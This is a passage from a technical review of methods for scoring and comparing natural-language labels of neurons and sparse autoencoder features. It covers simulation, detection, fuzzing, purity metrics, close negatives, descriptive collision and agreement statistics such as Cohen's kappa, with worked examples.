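Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $3,600 if the simulator handled all tokens in a single pass, and $18,700 if it handled them one at a time. Models that do not return probabilities for the tokens in a prompt allow only the second method. Paulo and colleagues also argue that predicting every token is unnecessary for SAE features. Such a feature is zero on nearly every token, so a label is useful mainly if it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They proposed four cheaper tests of how well a label does this.

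Detection would cost about $590 for the same number of features. The scorer reads a label and five shuffled texts and answers 1 or 0 for each text. If each row of the table above were a separate short text, "the word stop" would be right about both activating texts and three of the four others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the two groups, would be 88%. "Stop after don't" would be right about one of the two activating texts and all of the others, for 75%. Detection therefore puts the broad label well ahead, whereas simulation scoring put the narrow one slightly ahead. A label could also do well in detection if it described the right kind of text but the wrong word in it.

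Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with markers around some tokens and judges whether every marked token fits the label. In some texts, the marked tokens do not activate the feature. A label that describes the right words but too little of their context can still score well. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When markers surrounded a verb such as "is", the scorer recognized it as fitting the label. Without markers, it rejected texts that activate the feature and accepted others that do not.

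Fuzzing is also easier than simulation because the markers narrow down which parts of the text could activate the feature. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to identify which part of the address activates the feature. The markers can also make fuzzing too easy. In one public collection of fuzzing tests, Chen found that the number of markers often reveals the answer.

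The embedding test uses a small model to convert the label and the texts into embeddings, so it needs no language model to make judgments. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text lies closer to the label than a randomly chosen other text. The test costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. The label for a feature that activates on connecting words such as "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on the embedding test, where guessing would give 0.5. A label about words of movement and progression scored 0.74 on the embedding test because most of the activating texts did mention motion, but it scored 0.04 on simulation because the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words within those texts.

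Surprisal scoring tests whether a label makes activating texts easier to predict. For a text x and a label z, it computes

V = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the text after reading the label, and z₀ is the placeholder label "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the chance that V is higher for an activating text than for another text. A label about banking should raise the probability of texts about banks more than that of other texts. The method adds up probabilities over the whole text, so it is probably less sensitive to a feature that depends on a single word.

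### Testing what the feature does

These tests all compare a label with the inputs that activate a feature. Intervention scoring compares it with the feature's effect on the model's output. The model writes two continuations of each prompt, one normally and one with the feature artificially active. A second language model then calculates how probable the label is after reading each continuation. The score is

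S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

and it is high when the altered text makes the label easier to guess. A very strong intervention can make the model produce the same few words every time, and those would be easy to describe whatever the feature meant. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

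Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative relation between intervention and fuzzing scores, so a low score on an input-based test such as fuzzing is weak evidence that a feature has no meaning. Intervention scoring, in turn, does not show whether a label fits the texts that activate the feature.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues applied simulation and the four tests that need less compute to the same 800 labels and compared the resulting rankings. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of tests and each test's average correlation with the other four.

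| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – | 0.47 |

On average, detection correlates most with the other tests, and simulation least. Paulo and colleagues say surprisal correlates least, but simulation's average is lower in their own figures. Embedding and surprisal, which both score whole texts, correlate most closely with each other, followed by simulation and fuzzing, which both score tokens. If one labeler names a topic and another names a kind of word, the choice of test could therefore determine which label looks better.

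Part of the gap comes from weak simulators. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing the Llama simulator with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the correlation between simulation and fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and surprisal from 0.02 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 is still very low, so most of the gap seems to come from differences in what the tests measure.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the texts that activate their features. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. All of these figures compare how different evaluators judge the same labels, not how often labelers agree on a name.

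### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

A single score cannot show in what way a label fails. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore give each label four scores:

- **Clarity** tests whether the label is precise enough to produce activating texts. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score compares their activations with those of random texts. It is |2P − 1|, where P is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random one.
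- **Responsiveness** uses existing texts. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label, the method discards the unclear cases, and the same formula compares texts that fit with texts that do not.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations belong only to texts that fit the label.
- **Faithfulness** tests the feature's effect. If R₀ is the share of outputs that express the label when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share that any change to the feature achieves, the score is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀.

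The formula for purity is average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

The method ranks the texts by activation and moves a threshold down the list. At each threshold j, the precision pⱼ is the share of texts above it that fit the label, and the recall rⱼ is the share of all fitting texts that are above it.

Suppose that six of 100 texts activate a feature, and that the label fits only the first, third and fifth strongest. Precision is 1 at the first fitting text, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third. Purity is the average of these values, about 0.76. Responsiveness for the same label is about 0.98, because the three fitting texts activate the feature more strongly than almost all of the other 97, 94 of which don't activate it at all. Half of the activating texts don't fit the label, which lowers purity noticeably but barely affects responsiveness.

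A polysemantic feature would have low purity if its label named only one of its meanings, and Puri and colleagues show one such feature. But a label that is too narrow can also cause low purity when the feature has only one meaning. With a larger sample of texts, for example, "stop after don't" would lose purity because the feature also activates strongly on "won't stop". Another feature in Puri and colleagues' work had low purity because its label was too broad.

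A label can score low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts written from that label did not activate the feature. The other two scores were high, presumably because most of the sampled texts that mentioned a belt used the expression.

Puri and colleagues used these scores to check labels that Choi and colleagues had selected for their high simulation scores. Many of these labels had low purity. The 10% of features with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse. New labels by Puri and colleagues had much higher responsiveness and purity but slightly lower clarity. They had used FADE to refine their prompts, which may have favored their labels, but this would not explain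 why purity was lower among the features with the highest simulation scores.

### Simulation for image features

The same approach works for image models if the simulator can judge whether an image shows what the label describes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It estimates the probability that concept c is present in image x as

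P(c | x) = σ(α E(c) · E(x) + αβ)

where E(c) and E(x) are the embeddings of the concept and the image, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng set the constants α and β so that the probabilities matched the existing class labels of ImageNet images as closely as possible. For a label with one concept, this probability is the predicted activation. A label can also be a weighted sum, such as one number times "dog" plus another times "pet".

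The simulator can reuse each image's embedding for every label, so Oikarinen and Weng could test labels on 10,000 images that the labeling methods had not used. For features in ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for the best version of their own method, Linear Explanations. That method can combine up to ten concepts in a label, which probably explains part of its lead. *DUNE* (2026) uses a version of the test that allows only one concept per feature, so methods cannot gain from longer labels.

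Oikarinen and Weng argue that the labeler and the simulator should be different models. If both misunderstand a concept in the same way, a wrong label can receive a good score. For the same reason, a simulator related to one of two labelers could favor that labeler in a comparison. Their best labeler and their simulator both use SigLIP models, but the labeler kept its lead when they switched to a simulator from another family.

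They also adapted ablation scoring, a more compute-intensive test from the original OpenAI work. It replaces the feature's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's performance changes. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the feature's average activation. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the labels with the best correlations captured very little of what the features contribute to the network.

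Later work reuses the method or adapts it to other kinds of labels and models. *LINE* (2026) uses the same SigLIP simulator to evaluate a new labeler. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies simulation to labels that assign different concepts to different ranges of activation. If an image contains the concepts for a given range, the predicted activation is the middle of that range. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to predict activations on text. For images, it predicts activations for individual parts, which GPT-4o could not locate well enough, so it uses Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines objects matching a description.

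### Newer simulators for text

The original method needs the simulator's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. For this reason, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used a version of GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. One solution is to ask the simulator for written numbers, as van der Ben and colleagues do when they prompt Google's Gemini Flash to return a list of values between 0 and 10. This works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the answers no longer show how uncertain the simulator was.

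Another solution is to train a small open model for the task. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a label and a text. They trained the first version on randomly chosen labels and the second on the labels that the first had scored highest. In a test on 100 neurons, the trained simulator gave automatic labels an average score of 0.61 and a human expert's labels 0.55. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training gave the same labels 0.38 and 0.34. Both simulators scored the automatic labels higher, but the gap between the two simulators' scores means that scores from different simulators are not comparable. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that people would not recognize, and so give higher scores to labels that are less useful to a reader.

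Li and colleagues trained a simulator for SAE features in the same way, and the research lab Transluce has released it. Its scores give another example of labels that differ from the reference but predict activations at least as well. Labels from SelfIE, which prompts the model to describe its own internal state, scored 0.36 when the best of five attempts was used. Labels copied from the most similar feature in the training data were much closer to the reference but scored 0.34.

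*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) also used a simulator, training it to predict activations from 0 to 10 for neurons in models of protein sequences. The scoring measure has changed little, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still scores labels by the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text.

A more recent check compares a simulator's scores with correct and shuffled labels to test whether it uses the label at all. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on 49 SAE features. Its average score was 0.33 with the correct labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.19 and 0.02 on the same texts. The differences show that both simulators used the labels, but correct labels improved Jev's score much more.

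Jev also had a higher average score than GPT-4 across 400 of the original GPT-2 neurons, 0.197 against 0.160, with the same labels and texts. Most of that gain came from judging which excerpts activate a neuron, and about a quarter came from finding the right tokens within them. Jev had no advantage when Chen compared the order of the predicted activations instead of their values.

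## Can a score tell which of two labels is better?

Two competing labels usually receive different scores, but the higher score identifies the better label only if the scoring method penalizes the errors that the labels make. A method that never penalizes breadth will rank "animal" at least as high as "dog" for every feature. Existing methods differ widely in which errors they penalize, and they are hard to compare because each has its own vocabulary and procedure.

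### Activations and concepts as two lists

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that evaluations from 19 studies all compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector, a, records the feature's activation on every test input. The concept vector, c, records whether the label's concept is present in each of those inputs, or how probable it is. The score is some function of a and c. In simulation scoring, for example, c contains the simulator's predictions and the function is Pearson's correlation.

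Studies can therefore differ in the function they use, where c comes from (human annotators, a model's judgments, or the prompts used to generate the inputs), whether each entry represents a whole input or a part such as a token or pixel, and which inputs they choose. Two labels for the same feature are scored against the same a, so only c can differ. If both labels produce the same c on the test inputs, they get the same score, however different their wording.

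Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice of function with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The test set has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". Three common functions are

recall = (a · c) / Σa

precision = (a · c) / Σc

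IoU = (a · c) / (Σa + Σc − a · c)

where Σa counts the images that activate the neuron, Σc those that contain the concept, and a · c those that do both. IoU, or intersection over union, divides the number of images that do both by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
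| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives the correct label, "pet", the same perfect score as "animal", and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all three other labels.

A very common evaluation measures only recall. Researchers show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the label fits them. They don't check inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, so broadening a label can raise its score but never lower it. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues compared with their automatic scores may have a similar bias. Raters saw one text at a time and chose from four options, ranging from a label "not related" to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. A broad label could do well on that scale, so a high correlation with these ratings does not show that a scoring method can detect labels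 that are too broad.

### Adding and removing concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests of scoring functions. Both start from a feature and the concept vector c of its correct label. The missing-labels test randomly replaces about half of the ones in c with zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds ones at random until their number roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable function should give a lower score after either change.

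They applied the tests to 18 metrics, using both real features from image and text models and idealized features that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of features in every version of the tests. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union (IoU), and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for predicting activation changes.

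The table gives the results on real features for these five and for some that failed. The last column comes from a separate experiment on features with known concepts, such as the outputs of a classifier. This column measures how consistently correct pairings of features and labels outscored incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Features whose score fell with missing labels | Features whose score fell with extra labels | Separation of correct from incorrect labels |
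|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but Oikarinen and colleagues found it very sensitive to a feature's average activation. The comparison in the last column is also fairly easy, because most incorrect pairings join a feature to an unrelated concept, whereas two labelers often produce labels that are close in meaning. Precision did well in that comparison despite failing the missing-labels test.

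Most failures happen because features and concepts are rare. Suppose a feature activates on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. Precision and IoU are both 0.5. But the label correctly classifies all 10 activating texts and 9,980 of the other 9,990, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, almost the same as a perfect label's. AUC, the chance that an activating input gets a higher rating than a non-activating one, has the same weakness. Detection scores are usually balanced accuracies, and the embedding and surprisal tests report AUC.

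A small sample makes the problem worse. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels, they scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. A random 100 of the 9,990 non-activating texts would include any of the 10 errors only about one time in ten. A single error would lower balanced accuracy by half a percentage point.

Correlation loses its advantage when researchers mix the strongest activating inputs with random ones, as the original simulation scores did. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs, adding extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real features. A broad label is right on the strongly activating half of such a sample, and the random half rarely contains the inputs on which it is wrong, so the score behaves much like recall.

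Researchers oversample strong examples because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out, a purely random test set may contain no activating example of a rare feature, leaving its label untested. If a feature activates on one token in 10,000, a random selection of 1,000 tokens will miss it about 90% of the time. A fair comparison of two labels for a rare feature therefore needs either a very large random sample or a deliberate search for inputs where each label might fail.

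Generating test inputs from the label introduces the opposite bias. In the concept vector, the generated inputs count as containing the concept and all others count as lacking it, although some contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favor labels that are too specific. The Dart label in *SAEExplainer* did well on such a test, but a label for only one kind of Dart program might have done equally well, and the test would not have shown that this narrower label was incomplete.

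### An early audit of GPT-4's labels

Two years before these tests, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading a high score could be in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 labels were about the top 0.6% of the labels OpenAI had published.

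Their observational test looked for two kinds of error. To find inputs that fit the label but do not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. To find activating inputs that the label does not cover, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. GPT-4's labels contained real information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, but they were often wrong. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

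F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Among these high-scoring labels, a higher simulation score was no sign of greater accuracy, but simulation scores may still help tell poor labels from good ones.

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.5 if the test gives both years equal weight. The original simulation score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one random excerpt contains it is

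1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

for small p. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the test has only a 0.5% chance of including the year that the label gets wrong. A competing label that named only the year 2000 would then usually receive the same score.

The study also found labels with no definite concept vector. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark fits. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". The score for such a label depends on how the scorer interprets it, so two scorers could rank the same pair of labels differently.

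Huang and colleagues' intervention test examined whether neurons affect the model's behavior as their labels suggest. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with the values they take when the prompt mentions 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. On most of them, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels had about the same effect as choosing them at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing neurons by label worked much less well than choosing those whose activations matched the relevant words.

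This test cannot easily decide between two labels for one neuron. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer, so both labels would fail. Their figures come from the neurons of an old model and one 2023 labeler, and later labelers or SAE features may do better. The sampling problem is more general, because it follows from how rarely the decisive inputs occur.

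### Non-activating texts that resemble activating ones

A more efficient way to find a label's errors is to choose non-activating texts on which a plausible but wrong label would fail. In 2024, EleutherAI described random counterexamples as a weak test of precision and tried taking counterexamples from "neighbors", which are SAE features whose effects on the model's internal state point in similar directions. This version did not fully account for neighbors that activate together, so a text that activates a neighbor may also activate the feature under test.

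Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, developed this idea by selecting sentences by similarity as close negatives and using them to try to falsify a label. Using this evaluation, they report that existing labeling methods are biased and tend to produce labels that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity. They also propose labels made of separate components, and a labeler that repeatedly refines its label through a branching search. Both improved label quality in their experiments.

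The feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows why close negatives help separate two labels. Among 100 random non-activating texts, few or none will contain "stop", so the label "the word stop" has a balanced accuracy close to 1. If 50 of the 100 texts use the word in other ways, as in "bus stop", that label scores 0.75 on the same metric, while a label that includes the negative contraction still scores 1.

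The score depends on how researchers choose the negatives. If the similarity measure mostly reflects topic, the negatives will be harder for a label about a topic than for a label about a particular word. Close negatives are also much more common in the test than in ordinary text, so the score doesn't estimate how often the label would be wrong in practice. It is better for comparing two labels on the same texts than for describing one label's overall accuracy.

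The feature may also cause a failure on a close negative. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates texts similar to a feature's strongest examples and checks whether they activate it. Average sensitivity is lower in SAEs with more features. If a feature for pets misses some pictures of pets, "pet" will have imperfect precision, and a narrower label may score higher just because it excludes some of the misses.

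Counterexamples can also test one type of label across many features. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features thought to represent reasoning. Its counterexamples included texts that activate the feature and resemble reasoning in style but contain no reasoning. A label about reasoning and one about the style of reasoning would score equally well on ordinary examples, but texts like these can distinguish them.

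### One label for 101 features

Even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because it may describe other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision and treats it as the reverse of polysemanticity, because several features share one label.

McCann analyzed labels that human experts had written for 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels came from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traced how features work together. There were only 235 different labels, so each covered 3.07 features on average. 593 features, or 82.1%, shared a label with at least one other feature, and 40.3% shared one with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features from 18 different locations in the two models.

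The analysis also measures how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking one of 722 features at random involves log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits of uncertainty. After someone reads the label, the average uncertainty that remains is

H = Σ (n / 722) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels and n is the number of features with each one. A label used once contributes nothing, while "plural nouns" alone contributes about 0.93 bits. The total is 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. The labels therefore supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what full identification would require.

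Some of the shared labels hide differences that the experts noticed. Their notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts, several languages, and the prediction of words such as "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which a system loses if it keeps only the short label.

McCann then argues that detection scoring cannot reveal collisions. If two features have the same label and activate on exactly the same test texts, they must receive the same detection score, because the score depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature. The score therefore cannot show that the label identifies one feature and not the other.

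The proof is correct, but it covers only features with identical activations on the test texts, and in that case no label about inputs could separate them either. If one of the "plural nouns" features that concern algebra activates only on plural nouns in algebra, its label is too broad, and a test with enough plural nouns from other contexts would give the label a low score. Some collisions therefore occur simply because a label is too broad, which random non-activating texts fail to expose. McCann suggests that features with the same label will tend to have correlated activations and thus similar scores, but the study did not calculate any scores.

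One of McCann's two proposed corrections, collision-adjusted detection, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, so "plural nouns" would keep only 1/101 of its score. This requires no new model judgments, but it is a poor guide to which of two labels is better. A label that scores 0.9 and is shared by two features would fall to 0.45, below the 0.5 that a meaningless but unique label would get by chance. A labeler could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in the label.

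Discrimination scoring compares the feature with similar features directly:

1. It finds the k features whose activating texts overlap most with those of the target feature.
2. For each of these, it draws m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the target, and the other activates only the similar feature.
3. A language model reads the target's label and rates how likely each text is to activate the target.
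4. The score is the share of pairs in which the target's own text gets the higher rating.

A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5. With k = 8 and m = 4, the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. This method is the more useful correction for a dispute because researchers can test both labels on the same pairs. But it cannot work when two features always activate together, since no suitable pairs exist, and McCann did not test it with a language model.

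### Do automatic labels repeat as often?

McCann expects collisions to be at least as common in automatic labels, on the grounds that labelers see fewer examples than the experts did and write in a narrower style. The study did not measure this, and its sample probably overstates how often human labels repeat. Nearly all of the 15 most common labels concern grammatical number or gender. The project was studying tasks such as subject-verb agreement, so the experts were labeling many features with closely related roles. A random sample from a whole SAE would cover many more subjects. (The paper's counts for the two models also add up to 747, and the one duplicate it mentions does not account for the difference from 722.)

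Evidence on how often automatic labels repeat is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's neuron labels, or 27%, but this count includes many labels that were similar rather than identical. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 113 features with automatic labels from Neuronpedia had 111 distinct descriptions, so at most four features shared a label word for word. The sample is small and was selected for another purpose, but it is evidence against the claim that exact repetition must be worse in automatic labels.

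Length is a likely reason for the difference. The human labels averaged about three words, and a longer phrase is less likely to recur exactly even when it describes the same thing. Labelers that choose from a fixed word list are more likely to give different features the same label. CLIP-Dissect, for example, labeled 19 features in one layer "green". For labelers that write freely, counting identical labels probably understates the problem, and nobody can infer its size from the 82.1% figure. That figure also measures how often different features share a label, not how often two labelers agree about the same feature.

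### When a score can settle a dispute

A score can show which of two labels is better when they predict different activations and the test includes enough of the inputs on which they differ. For feature 62551, those inputs are texts about online selling that do not involve Redbubble. The random non-matching examples in the LessWrong post probably included few of them. A better test would measure the feature's activation on such texts, including some that are not among its existing examples. The e-commerce label is better if most of these texts activate the feature, and the Redbubble label is better if few do.

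Even then, the higher-scoring label may be wrong, since neither label covers the release note or the article about the bandit. When both labels are wrong, their ranking can depend on the mix of inputs. In the pets example, "dog" has an IoU of 0.67 and "animal" has 0.5. If a cat replaces one of the two dogs, "dog" falls to 0.33 and "animal" stays at 0.5. The ranking reverses although the neuron and the labels are the same, so researchers who want to know which label is better in general have to decide what range of inputs they mean.

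A fair comparison also has to use the same scorer for both labels and the same test inputs, held out from both labelers. The scorer should interpret vague wording consistently. The metric has to penalize a label both for missing activations and for predicting extra ones, and the gap between the two scores has to be larger than the variation from randomly resampling the examples. Both labels also have to describe the same aspect of the feature, because an input-based score puts a label that describes the feature's effects at a disadvantage even when that label is right.

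## How is agreement measured, and how much agreement have studies found?

A score measures how well a label fits its feature, but measuring disagreement requires comparing labelers or evaluators with each other. Studies that report "agreement" do this in different ways. Some compare the labels themselves, some check whether two evaluators give high scores to the same features, and some check whether people and an automatic test rank the same labeler highest. High agreement on one of these measures doesn't imply high agreement on another. For example, two labelers that both do well on simple features and badly on complicated ones would have strongly correlated scores even if they never gave a feature the same label.

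### Labels from a shared list

When two labelers choose from the same list, their labels either match or do not, but some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) defines it as

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

where Pr(a) is the observed share of matches and Pr(e) is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. By the convention in that paper, values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial" and values above 0.8 are "high".

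In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied three labelers to the same 64 neurons of an image classifier trained on ten kinds of scene. CLIP-Dissect chose labels from its usual 20,000 words. Concept Induction, their proposed method, used formal logic to search about two million Wikipedia concepts for one that covered the strongly activating images and excluded the weakly activating ones. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in both groups of images and named what distinguished the two groups.

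Dalal and colleagues did not calculate how often the labels agreed, but they published all of them. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both have labels for 48 neurons, and the two labels are the same for only two of these, "bathroom" and "bedroom". Exact matching is a harsh test because GPT-4 had no fixed list. Sorting the labels into indoor and outdoor scenes creates a shared list with two entries. Five neurons have a label that does not clearly belong to either, such as "file" or "eyeglasses". The other 43 divide as follows:

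| | GPT-4: indoor | GPT-4: outdoor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: indoor | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| CLIP-Dissect: outdoor | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 43 |

The labelers agree on 25 of the 43 neurons, so Pr(a) is 0.581. The chance that both would say "indoor" if their choices were unrelated is 32/43 × 28/43, and the chance that both would say "outdoor" is 11/43 × 15/43. These add up to 0.574, and

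κ = (0.581 − 0.574) / (1 − 0.574) ≈ 0.02

The 58% agreement rate therefore shows almost no agreement beyond chance. Sorting the labels involves some judgment, but kappa is still only 0.11 if "restaurants", one of CLIP-Dissect's most frequent labels, counts as outdoor.

Poor labels explain much of this result. Dalal and colleagues tested each label on images from a Google search for it. For 31 of CLIP-Dissect's 48 labels, the neuron activated less often on the matching images than on images for other labels. The same was true of only four of GPT-4's 50 labels. So in most of these disagreements, one label has some support and the other has none.

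Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. Suppose two labelers sort 100 features into "topic" and "grammar". Both choose "topic" for 92 features, and each chooses "grammar" for four features that the other calls "topic". They agree 92% of the time, but they would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Similarly, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed on 92.6% of their judgments with a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly all the items belonged to one category. A kappa value is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each category.

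### Labels in free text

Language-model labelers usually write their own phrases, which rarely match word for word. The easiest way to compare such labels is to compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This measures how closely the labels are related in meaning, but there is no set threshold for agreement. Low similarity does not always mean the labels conflict, as with feature 62551. Counting shared words is even less reliable. For one ResNet-101 feature in the study by Bouanani and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect returned "miniature schnauzer" and Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) returned "miniature golf", which share a word but name unrelated things.

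A judge, either a person or a language model, can instead decide how two labels are related. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified pairs of descriptions of SAE features. One description in each pair covers the inputs that activate the feature, and the other covers the feature's effect on the model's output. A pair could be equivalent, a shift from one meaning to a related one, or a break. For example, the pair would be a shift if the feature activates on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute". Among features for which both descriptions were reliable, 70.7% of the pairs were not equivalent. As in the smaller comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, two different descriptions can both be correct.

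Judges also disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately decide whether descriptions passed their tests. The models made the same decision for 87.1% of the output descriptions and 80.4% of the descriptions that connect inputs to outputs. These figures do not correct for chance. If each model had passed 80% of the descriptions, for example, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, and 80.4% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39.

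The most direct way to measure agreement is to compare the activations that two labels predict. This can give a different answer from reading the labels, as another feature from Bouanani and colleagues shows. Several methods named it "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP named it "spider web". The labels look similar, and almost all of the images that activate the feature most strongly contain both a spider and a web. But the fifth-strongest image shows a web without a spider. Of the pictures generated from these labels, only those for "spider web" activated the feature strongly.

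Measured agreement between two such labels depends on the test images. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 30 show a spider and 20 show a web, including 15 that show both. The labels "spider" and "spider web" make the same prediction for 980 photographs (98%), mostly because 965 show neither. Intersection over union, which ignores photographs where both labels predict no activation, is 15/35, or 0.43. If the test used only the 15 photographs that show both, the labels would agree perfectly. A comparison that relies on a feature's strongest examples can therefore miss a conflict between labels.

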